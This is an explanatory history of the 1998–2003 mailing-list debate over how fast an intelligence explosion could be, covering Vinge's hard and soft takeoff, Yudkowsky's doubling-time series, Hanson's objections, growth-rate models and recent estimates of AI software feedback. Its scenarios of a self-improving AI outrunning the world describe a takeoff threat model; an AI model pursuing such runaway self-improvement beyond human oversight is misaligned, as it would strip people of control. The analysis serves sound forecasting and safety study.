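# How fast could an intelligence explosion be? The extropian and Singularity Institute debate, 1998–2003

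## Who was arguing, where, and what "fast" meant

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones, leaving human intellect far behind. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. About 35 years later, members of two Internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over how long the process would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence thought that smarter-than-human minds could bring centuries of technological progress within days. Robin Hanson, Max More and others expected the change to take years or decades, because even a brilliant machine would have to wait for experiments and work through slow institutions.

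### The lists and the people

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a society of technological optimists. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the institute in 1990, and the e-mail list followed in 1991. The institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* of 1997 listed Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation and Dynamic Optimism among its principles. So the dispute about speed was largely among people who already believed that technology would remake human life. Neither More nor Hanson thought superhuman machines impossible.

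Yudkowsky found the list too idle. He wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) that it threw off "sparkles of concentrated future shock", but members complained that it gave too little attention to what anyone should do now. He started a separate list for people who wanted to act. That September, he asked in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999) how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had found their first funders and volunteers. The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. Its goal, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yudkowsky* (2005), was to develop a theory of "Friendly", reliably altruistic AI and turn it into software. The institute called the program it hoped to write a *seed AI*, meaning an AI that understands its own design and improves it.

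Much of this later discussion took place on the SL4 list. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. His 2002 notice *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* describes a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics" and thanks the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server. The SL4 and extropian communities overlapped a good deal.

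Vernor Vinge, whose claims started the argument, taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Yudkowsky, Vinge's most ardent reader, turned nineteen in the middle of the 1998 discussion; the EA Forum gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979. Hanson was an economist, then at Berkeley on a health policy fellowship. More, a philosopher, was president of the Extropy Institute. Nick Bostrom worked in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, where he was trying to found a branch of philosophy "whose aim is prediction" (Bostrom 1997, *Predictions from Philosophy?*). Anders Sandberg was a Swedish computational neuroscientist. Ben Goertzel built AI systems and later chaired the company Novamente. Samantha Atkins was a software engineer who posted often. Robert Bradbury had devised the "Matrioshka brain", a design for nested shells of computers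 around a star.

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than the people who designed it could. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

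The argument describes a loop but does not specify how fast it runs. A round of redesign might take an hour or ten years, and it might improve the machine a lot or very little. The pace depends on the *returns to self-improvement*, meaning how much extra capability a machine gets from using a given gain in intelligence to improve itself further. The loop runs away if these returns hold up, but it may look like ordinary progress if every gain makes the next one harder to find. Good's conclusion depends on the returns holding up, which his premises do not establish.

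Vinge took up the idea in a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He used the word *Singularity* for the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four possible routes to such intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely tied to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or people might use biology to improve the brain directly. Vinge called the network and interface routes *intelligence amplification*, a term that also covers making people smarter with drugs, genes or implants. He suspected that intelligence amplification was easier than pure AI. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

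Vinge based his case for speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which tests every variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials much faster still would bring a similar jump, and that they would produce even more intelligent machines, each arriving sooner than the last. Critics kept returning to the passage where he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening and replied that he had only analogies, the best being the rise of humankind.

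The comparison suggests that a new way of thinking speeds up adaptation, but it gives no reason to expect a month rather than a decade. Vinge also gave more than one speed. On the same pages, he described the old rules vanishing "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and expected developments once thought a million years off to arrive "in the next century".

The essay's distinction between *weak* and *strong superhumanity* proved more durable. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind thinks in a qualitatively better way. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would lead to one human insight. The distinction matters for any estimate of speed because faster hardware by itself produces only weak superhumanity.

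### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought that discussion of the Singularity was too unfocused to test. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he therefore invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Those who were invited but didn't comment included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. The surviving comments come mostly from list regulars and science-fiction writers, and Hanson represented economics almost alone.

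More doubted two of Vinge's assumptions about speed. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. The second was that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge replied to the second that he did expect a "superfast" transition, citing the same comparison with evolution he had given Bostrom. He added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. The worst case he could think of was a fast transition during an arms race, with two states spying on each other's programs and taking huge risks in the final hours.

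In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people will grant that superhuman AI may appear eventually and that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to picture. Vinge had shortened that billion years to a few, and Hanson wanted the argument for doing so. He thought Vinge's admission that a slower transition was possible showed that Vinge was reasonable but did not support the fast one.

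Vinge's answer reached the list on 16 September and provided the terms used in the debate. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, described three possible outcomes: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. He did not say how long either takeoff would take. As the terms came to be used, a *hard takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in hours, days or weeks, and a *soft takeoff* is the same passage over years or decades. Some list members called a soft takeoff the "Slow Singularity".

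The likely speed depended on the route. AI had a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it arrived. *Uploads*, human minds copied into computers, would at first be only weakly superhuman because running faster would not make them wiser, though the outside world would still see them as superhuman. In the "Metaman" scenario, humanity and its machines gradually grow into one global organism. Vinge expected that takeoff to be very gentle, and recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

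Vinge then ranked the outcomes as a bettor would, calling the exercise "really foolish":

1. a very hard takeoff, with the intelligence spread finely across many small connected systems;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman.

Vinge ranked the outcomes but gave no probabilities. The ranking is odd because his top two guesses are the extremes, a hard takeoff and then nothing happening, while the gentle transition that his critics thought most natural comes below both. Anyone who cites him as a prophet of the hard takeoff should also cite his second guess.

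He had worked out that second outcome in his reply to More, where he called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and roughly the computing power that a dollar buys, doubles about every two years (its *doubling time*). Under the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *S*, rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, *H*, so that *S* = *k* log *H*. Each doubling of *H* adds a fixed amount, *k* log 2, to *S*. Software therefore improves only linearly while hardware grows exponentially, and large projects keep collapsing under their own complexity. Vinge did not claim the law was true, and admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on engineering large systems step by predictable step. If they turned to unpredictable,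 biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in the way we describe animals.

Hanson gave up the same day. Vinge's core concept had shrunk to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim includes a rate of change. As Hanson complained, Vinge held dramatic opinions about the pace of change but did not treat them as part of the concept and would not defend them at length. That left Yudkowsky to defend them.

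### Four questions under one word

Hanson was frustrated because people who argued about whether "the Singularity" would be fast were often answering different questions, and they continued to do so after the 1998 discussion.

One question is when superhuman AI will arrive. Vinge's range was 2005 to 2030, and Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for the first third of the twenty-first century. The arrival date doesn't determine the pace afterwards, so an AI first built after 2300 might still surpass its makers in an afternoon. A second question is how fast the AI improves once it reaches human level, which is what "takeoff" strictly refers to. A third is how fast the rest of the world then changes, since an AI could become highly intelligent overnight and still need years to build a factory. The last is whether anyone can predict the result.

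In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom similarly separated three claims in the word "singularity". *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that beyond some point we can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.

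Bostrom gave examples in which some of these claims hold and others do not. If engineers mastered *molecular nanotechnology*, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, while AI lagged behind, progress would be very fast by present standards. But there would be so much design work that most goods would take several years to switch to the new method, and Bostrom would not call that a singularity. If superintelligence came first and nanotechnology lagged, nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time.

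His third claim drew the most criticism in 1998, but it matters least to the question of speed. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, had already pointed out that a singularity defined by unpredictability depends on the observer. It would not occur for anyone who could make one meaningful prediction, however drastically the world was changing. He wanted to call that idea "the horizon" and keep "singularity" for immensely accelerated change. He and Sandberg both worried that unpredictability served as an excuse to stop thinking. If nothing about the outcome can be known, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good one. Vinge removed most of the disagreement by weakening "unknowable" to "less understandable".

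Bostrom's concept of verticality, however, combines how fast an AI improves with how fast the world changes. More treats these as two separate assumptions, which is more useful for judging the claim that the world could be transformed within days, because that claim requires both to hold.

More and Hanson criticized different versions of Vinge's forecast. More took Vinge to mean hours, days or weeks, while Hanson took him to mean "a few years" and thought that radical enough. A three-year transition would therefore confirm the forecast on Hanson's reading but refute it on More's. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer and one of the thirteen commentators, has a passage in *Excerpts from The Spike* about what a newly conscious machine might build "five months after that".

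### Yudkowsky's complaint about Kurzweil

A different confusion arose as the word "Singularity" became popular. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, used it when discussing long-term exponential progress, especially in computing. Goertzel praised him on SL4 for helping the public understand the subject. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil was explaining something else.

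Yudkowsky cited two remarks by Kurzweil as evidence. In an online conversation with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but did not expect the Singularity to start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. At a Foresight meeting, Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil replied that this was one more reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found both answers bizarre. As he understood it, Kurzweil expected industry to produce superhuman minds like any other product and then continue at the same rate. A thousand dollars would buy one human brain's worth of computing, and a decade later it would buy a thousand brains' worth, without the first brains having sped up progress.

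The complaint identifies a real disagreement. Vinge and Yudkowsky think greater intelligence changes the rate of progress. Kurzweil, according to Yudkowsky's recollection of a conversation, sees it as one result of steady progress. That view is more reasonable than Yudkowsky made it sound. If each doubling of computer power is harder to achieve than the one before, ever faster designers may be needed just to keep computer power growing along the same curve. This is a position on the returns to self-improvement, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain why.

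His account of the word's history was weaker. Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians that the acceleration version was a "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme" and that Vinge's was the original. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky 2001), which reprints his letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, gives a fuller account. There he credited Vinge with first applying the term to the future, by analogy with a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. In his account, others then extended graphs until they reached infinity. One such curve, fitted to world population, did so in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence. But Vinge's own essay quotes an older use, from the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of "ever-accelerating progress" that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann was thus using the word in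 the acceleration sense decades before Kurzweil. Vinge told Sandberg that the word could reasonably have several meanings and that he claimed only one.

Later academic use blurred the terms again. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a *rapid* increase to superintelligence. That definition includes the speed that people on the two lists were disputing.

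### The exchanges in order

- 1996: Yudkowsky publishes the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, with its series of ever-shorter doubling times.
- September 1997: Bostrom proposes on the Extropians list to separate "singularity" from "horizon".
- September 1998: Hanson runs the discussion of Vinge's concept, and Vinge introduces his three outcomes.
- April 1999: Yudkowsky announces a list for Singularitarians.
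- 2000: *Dr. Dobb's Journal* prints Yudkowsky's letter in March, and the Singularity Institute opens.
- May 2001: list members dispute whether a superintelligence could transform the world within days.
- June 2002: Yudkowsky attacks Kurzweil's use of the word on SL4.
- 2003: Bostrom (2003), in *When machines outsmart humans*, tells readers of the journal *Futures* that the prerequisites for human-level AI will probably be attainable within fifty years.

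## The argument from ever-shorter doubling times

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for speed is a sum. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AIs as capable as those engineers then take over the work, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes one year by the calendar, the next takes six months and the next three. The intervals add up to a finite total:

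2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year, computing speed is infinite.

The sum comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005) copied its opening lines onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In these lines, computing speed doubles first "every two years", then "every two years of work" and then "every two subjective years of work". Subjective time is time as the worker experiences it. The lines give 2021 as the year computers would match the brain's raw processing power. The version Hanson read in 1998 had a date of about 2035.

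### What the sum depends on

The arithmetic is correct, but it yields a forecast only if all of the following hold:

- AIs can do the whole of a chip researcher's job as well as people do it, on the computers of the day.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before.
- Only thought takes time. Nobody waits for a factory, a delivery or the result of an experiment.
- The AIs move onto each new generation of chips at once.
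- Chips can go on getting faster for as long as the series runs.

The assumption that only thought takes time fails long before the AIs' speed becomes infinite. After 19 doublings, they think half a million times as fast as at the start, and designing, manufacturing and installing the chips for the twentieth doubling has to take just two minutes.

The argument can still hold if each doubling takes more effort than the last. If each takes *h* times as much thought as the one before, each interval is *h*/2 times as long as the previous one. The total is then eight years instead of four if *h* is 1.5, and forty years if *h* is 1.9. At exactly 2, the growing difficulty cancels the growing speed, so every doubling takes two years and Moore's Law continues unchanged. Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky at the Foresight meeting amounts to this case. If *h* is above 2, progress slows down.

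Yudkowsky thought that even four years was "a fairly pessimistic projection", since the series counts only faster thought and leaves out better thought.

### Hanson's and Sullivan's objections

On 18 September 1998, two days after he gave up on Vinge, Hanson raised the series on the Extropians email list (1998) and called it the closest he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". He looked for a general law that would make it true and checked two candidates against history.

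Hanson doubted that the pace of hardware improvement depends on all the thinking in the world, human and artificial. The human population grew for a long time while computers did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in hardware's doubling time. He also wondered why animal brains didn't count. If only thinking about hardware matters, the growing number of chip researchers over the previous half-century should have shortened the doubling time in proportion. Hanson did not believe it had, though he had to ask the list whether anyone had figures. He doubted that a crowd of computer researchers would have achieved much in 1700, or that doubling their number the next year would halve the doubling time.

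These objections damage any theory in which more researchers bring proportionally faster progress, but the series is about researchers who think faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later illustrated the distinction with the software developers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred people working for a year do not achieve what ten people achieve in ten years, because some steps have to wait for others. A faster thinker gets through those steps faster too. Hanson had evidence about the effect of adding researchers, but nobody had evidence about the effect of speeding up their thinking, because every engineer in history had thought at roughly the same speed.

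The programmer Hal Finney had made a different argument on 7 September. He suggested that computers had not yet sped up progress because they supplied too little of the world's thinking power, but that they would supply most of it in a few decades. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. In Finney's version, computers take over most of the thinking but do not get any quicker at improving themselves, so the doubling times never shrink.

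Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out that the loop in Yudkowsky's essay already existed. Engineers used programs to lay out new chips and to simulate them before anyone built them, so each generation of chips helped to design the next. Yet Yudkowsky had described Moore's Law as the achievement of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan doubted that engineers could have produced the current chips in two years without the previous ones, and thought they might never have managed it. Even with this help, growth had stayed exponential. He could see that computers might one day supply the ideas as well, but he saw no reason why growth would then be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

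Sullivan was right that feedback alone does not produce an explosion, but his example includes work that faster computers do not speed up. Suppose computers do half the work of a two-year design cycle, and people and factories do the other half. Doubling the speed of the computers cuts the cycle to 18 months, doubling it again cuts it to 15, and no computer can bring it below 12. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He thought it "way off base" to expect chip progress to fall back to its 1998 pace. If he was right, computers had contributed only a modest part of the speed, and no one should have expected more than steady exponential growth from them. This history does not show what happens once AIs replace the people, but the factories would still limit the cycle in the same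 way.

### "A metaphor, not a projection"

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same afternoon and stopped defending most of the series. He said he had meant it to introduce the idea of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. "Recursive Moore's Law" was not plausible as a scenario, he wrote, because nothing justified the endless doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He added that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself.

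He kept what he called a "least-case argument". He argued that once technology can improve the minds that produce technology, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and the curve that humans produced no longer applies. People who accept that the world will become unrecognisable in a million years, but expect it to happen at a comfortable speed, are extrapolating that curve. He added that anyone who studies positive feedback, from biologists working on sexual selection to marketers of competing standards, knows that it speeds things up and pushes them to extremes.

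This is a good reason to distrust the old curve, but it does not show what the new curve would be. Money in a savings account also grows by positive feedback, yet it grows at the same percentage every year. In Yudkowsky's own examples, growth eventually stops: a peacock's tail gets so long that the bird can no longer escape predators, and a winning standard runs out of customers. In the same message, he nevertheless predicted that with a computer equal to the human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", a range that spans a factor of nearly nine thousand.

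Readers continued to treat the series as a calculation. In August 2001 Charles Hixson, who had just reread the essay, started with a doubling time of 18 months as of that March, halved it at every step (18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months) and found that the curve went vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could begin only after human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips. Until then, computers would keep doubling every 18 months. Hixson had also estimated the cost of a minimal computer for a seed AI, using a specification of 32 processors at 2 GHz. Yudkowsky said he had pulled the number "out of thin air" to have an example.

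Hixson's date came from a plain misreading. But Yudkowsky then wrote that with human-equivalent AI the curve would probably go vertical after "a couple of weeks, not a couple of years", since better software and extra hardware would easily make the AI superintelligent. That is about a hundred times faster than the sum in the essay. He had disowned his only worked calculation and replaced it with a much stronger claim, for which he gave reasons but no calculation.

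### An engineer that makes itself 1% smarter

The argument depends on an assumption that Hanson had already described in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He imagined an engineer whose task is to redesign itself to be 1% smarter. Being smarter shortens every mental task, including the next redesign. People who expect an explosion assume that the next 1% is exactly as hard to find as the last.

If the first redesign takes a month, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third 1/1.01², and so on. The infinite series adds up to 101 months, or a little under eight and a half years. If the first redesign takes a day, the total is 101 days. If the first takes a month but each redesign is 1% harder than the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence. Every step then takes a month, and the engineer doubles its intelligence about every 70 months forever. If each step is 2% harder, the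 engineer still improves without limit, but ever more slowly, and the seventieth step takes about twice as long as the first.

Hanson expected further improvements to get harder because people look for the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling adds less and less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers and better communications had in effect been making engineers much smarter for decades, but Moore's Law had not sped up, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

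The evidence about students and factory workers is weaker than it looks. A student who learns how to learn still has the same brain afterwards, so the example covers only the gains possible within a fixed design. The evidence about engineers is more relevant, though their brains were fixed too. Hanson showed that rising difficulty is normal, but not that difficulty rises faster than ability would in a mind that could rebuild itself.

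### What the exponent does

One equation covers all these cases:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

Here *I* is the machine's capability, *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* expresses the returns to self-improvement. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the proportional growth rate, *kI*^(*p*−1). If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as the machine improves. If *p* equals 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, it rises as the machine improves, and *I* reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up, or hyperbolic growth.

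The table starts with *I* = 1 and *k* = 0.25 per year, so every machine in it initially grows at 25% a year.

| *p* | First three doublings take | 1,024 times the starting level after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3, 4.7 and 6.6 years | 248 years | never |
| 1 | 2.8, 2.8 and 2.8 years | 28 years | never |
| 1.1 | 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |

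The last row is Yudkowsky's series. Here *p* = 2, because each doubling takes the same effort and thinking speed rises in proportion to chip speed.

Much of the debate is mistaken in treating *p* = 1 as the border between a soft and a hard takeoff, because a takeoff in days requires a very short first doubling, whatever the exponent. The machine in the row for 1.1 is heading for a mathematical singularity, yet it needs twenty years for its first thousandfold gain, against twenty-eight for plain exponential growth. A machine with *p* = 1 that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold in ten days without any singularity.

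The value of *p* also depends on the scale used to measure *I*. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, plots the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Over more than 30 years, hardware and algorithms improved exponentially while the ratings rose in a straight line, which looks like strong evidence for poor returns when capability is measured by rating. Measured by the odds of winning, the same programs improved exponentially. A program rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, and every 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Neither scale measures how much sooner a better program would find the next improvement, which is the only sense of "capability" that matters for the loop.

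### Sandberg's review of the models

Sandberg, who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, collected the available mathematics in 2010 in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The paper includes the growth equation as the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen applied it to knowledge. They accepted only *p* = 1, because a higher exponent leads to infinite knowledge in a finite time, which is impossible, and a lower one means that knowledge must have started from zero at some date in the past.

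Sandberg thought they were asking too much, since no model of growth has to hold for all time. If a curve fits well for a while but reaches infinity at some date, some other factor will take over near that date, and the growth before it may still be extreme. He also observed that economists often seemed to choose their equations to exclude explosive growth. Its rarity in published models is therefore poor evidence against it.

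The oldest model of an AI takeoff in the review comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, who published it in 1985. In it, a community of computer scientists spends money at a fixed rate on AIs that join the community. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, with a doubling time inversely proportional to the size of the community. Sandberg found that, with an initial doubling time of four years, the model reaches infinity in under five years at one level of spending, in about eleven years at a tenth of it, and in about twenty-one at a hundredth. So with a hundredfold cut in spending, the explosion takes only four or five times as long. But the model assumes that twice as many researchers halve the doubling time, a law that Hanson rejected in 1998.

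Hans Moravec tried several versions of Vinge's idea and found that a small change in the formula can determine whether growth stays finite. If knowledge *X* grows at a rate of *X*(1 + log *X*), it grows very fast but stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, *X* reaches infinity in a finite time. While *X* is close to 1, both formulas are close to ordinary exponential growth, so early data would hardly distinguish them. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil found it hard to justify any exponent above 1. He argued that the value of the Internet to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users.

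Sandberg's most solid finding was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also concluded that growth would become extremely rapid if people could cheaply copy skilled minds, whether AIs or uploads. But he could not find a model of how an intelligence explosion itself might happen. The existing models add researchers or make them cheaper, but none includes a mind that becomes better at designing minds.

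### Yudkowsky's second attempt

Yudkowsky took up that gap in 2013. He called the returns to self-improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

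Yudkowsky used the reactor to show that a small change near a threshold can have enormous effects, but the example illustrates the role of *k* at least as well. Growth is exponential in both cases, with *p* = 1, and the difference between two minutes and a tenth of a second comes from the length of the cycle. An AI that improves by rewriting its software or renting more computers has a short cycle, while one that needs a new chip factory has a long one.

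He described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If it adds those to its effort, the total improvement rises only to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. In an "intelligence combustion", which he tentatively attributed to Hanson, AIs gradually raise the growth rate of the whole world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves itself so quickly that the rest of the world barely matters.

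The evidence Yudkowsky listed is mixed. Human ancestors did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. Intel had to invest exponentially more in each generation of chips, but the chips improved faster than the investment grew. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that nobody should settle the question by choosing the curve they prefer.

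The old series reappears in the report with intervals of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Yudkowsky wrote that "we might not believe this as a quantitative estimate" but should still see a hint in it. Chips become harder to design as they improve, yet human engineers, who think no faster than before, have kept up an exponential pace. An explosion would fail only if the difficulty jumped just as AIs took over the research, and he saw no reason for such a coincidence. In his extreme case, minds running a million times faster than ours would live through a year of thought in 31 seconds and the time from Socrates to Turing in under 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

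That is a strong reply to anyone who expects Moore's Law to continue unchanged, but it does not show that the takeoff would take only days. Other things besides a jump in difficulty could slow the AIs. They might have to wait for experiments, for example. To a mind that fast, a week-long experiment would seem to take nearly twenty thousand years. Yudkowsky acknowledged that fast minds would also need fast tools and sensors, and called his predictions "vague" and "qualitative".

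The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, judging a new case by the record of similar ones, and he distrusted quantities such as "difficulty" that nobody can measure. Yudkowsky cited the economist Robert Lucas, who had shown in 1976 why a well-measured relation between inflation and unemployment broke down when the government tried to exploit it. He argued that measured curves hold only while their causes stay the same, and that AI researchers would change the causes. Both warnings are sound, and together they rule out confidence in either a hard takeoff or familiar patterns of growth.

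### Thorstad and the falling productivity of research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies entirely with the hypothesis's supporters. He points out that the hypothesis requires machines to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain is complete after 17.9, and the curve reaches infinity at 18.

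Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites the figures on chips that Hanson had asked for in 1998. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's Law going only by using far more labour and capital.

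Yudkowsky's series still adds up to a finite time despite the eighteenfold fall. The fall spans 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. With *h* = 1.14 in place of 1, the series adds up to about four years and eight months instead of four years. In the growth equation, *p* falls from 2 to about 1.8, still far above 1. Yudkowsky's report makes the same point with a remark from the researcher Carl Shulman that Intel does not employ 343 million people. Intel would have needed a workforce on that scale if research effort had to grow as fast as the chips improved.

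The calculation holds only if faster thinking can replace everything the industry added, and much of that was capital. AIs that think a thousand times faster do not get a thousand times as many laboratories. So Thorstad's figures are stronger evidence against the assumption that only thought takes time than against the assumption of equal effort.

His warning about *sustained* growth is harder to answer. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve fitted well until about 1970, when growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Moore's Law is also a doubtful base for a long extrapolation, since by Thorstad's account most forecasters think it has ended or will end this decade. Sandberg's survey shows that increasing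 returns are common in growth models, so an exponent above 1 is hard to call extraordinary, but it would be extraordinary for such growth to continue through a thousandfold gain without meeting some other limit.

### Estimates for AI software research

Since 2025 researchers have tried to measure the returns, focusing on a feedback loop in software rather than chips. An AI that finds a better training method can use it on the computers it already has, without waiting for a factory to make new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore holds hardware constant. Published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, it examines what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development.

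The method compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings *r* doublings of software. If AIs then do the research, and twice the software means twice the effort, the growth equation follows with *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. Doubling times shrink only if *r* is greater than 1. At *r* = 2, *p* is 1.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. At *r* = 1.2, it takes about nine times as long.

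To measure software progress, Forethought looked at how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls:

- For image recognition, the computing power needed for training halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.
- For translation and the board game Go, it halved every four to six months, though over shorter periods and on rougher data.
- For large language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14.
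- The cost of running language models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.
- Among computer algorithms in general, close to half of the families hardly improved at all on large problems.

Forethought settled on a software doubling time of about six months for language models. At that rate, *r* exceeds 1 if the research workforce takes more than six months to double. Forethought concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. On this estimate, the feedback would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and AI progress would accelerate even on fixed hardware.

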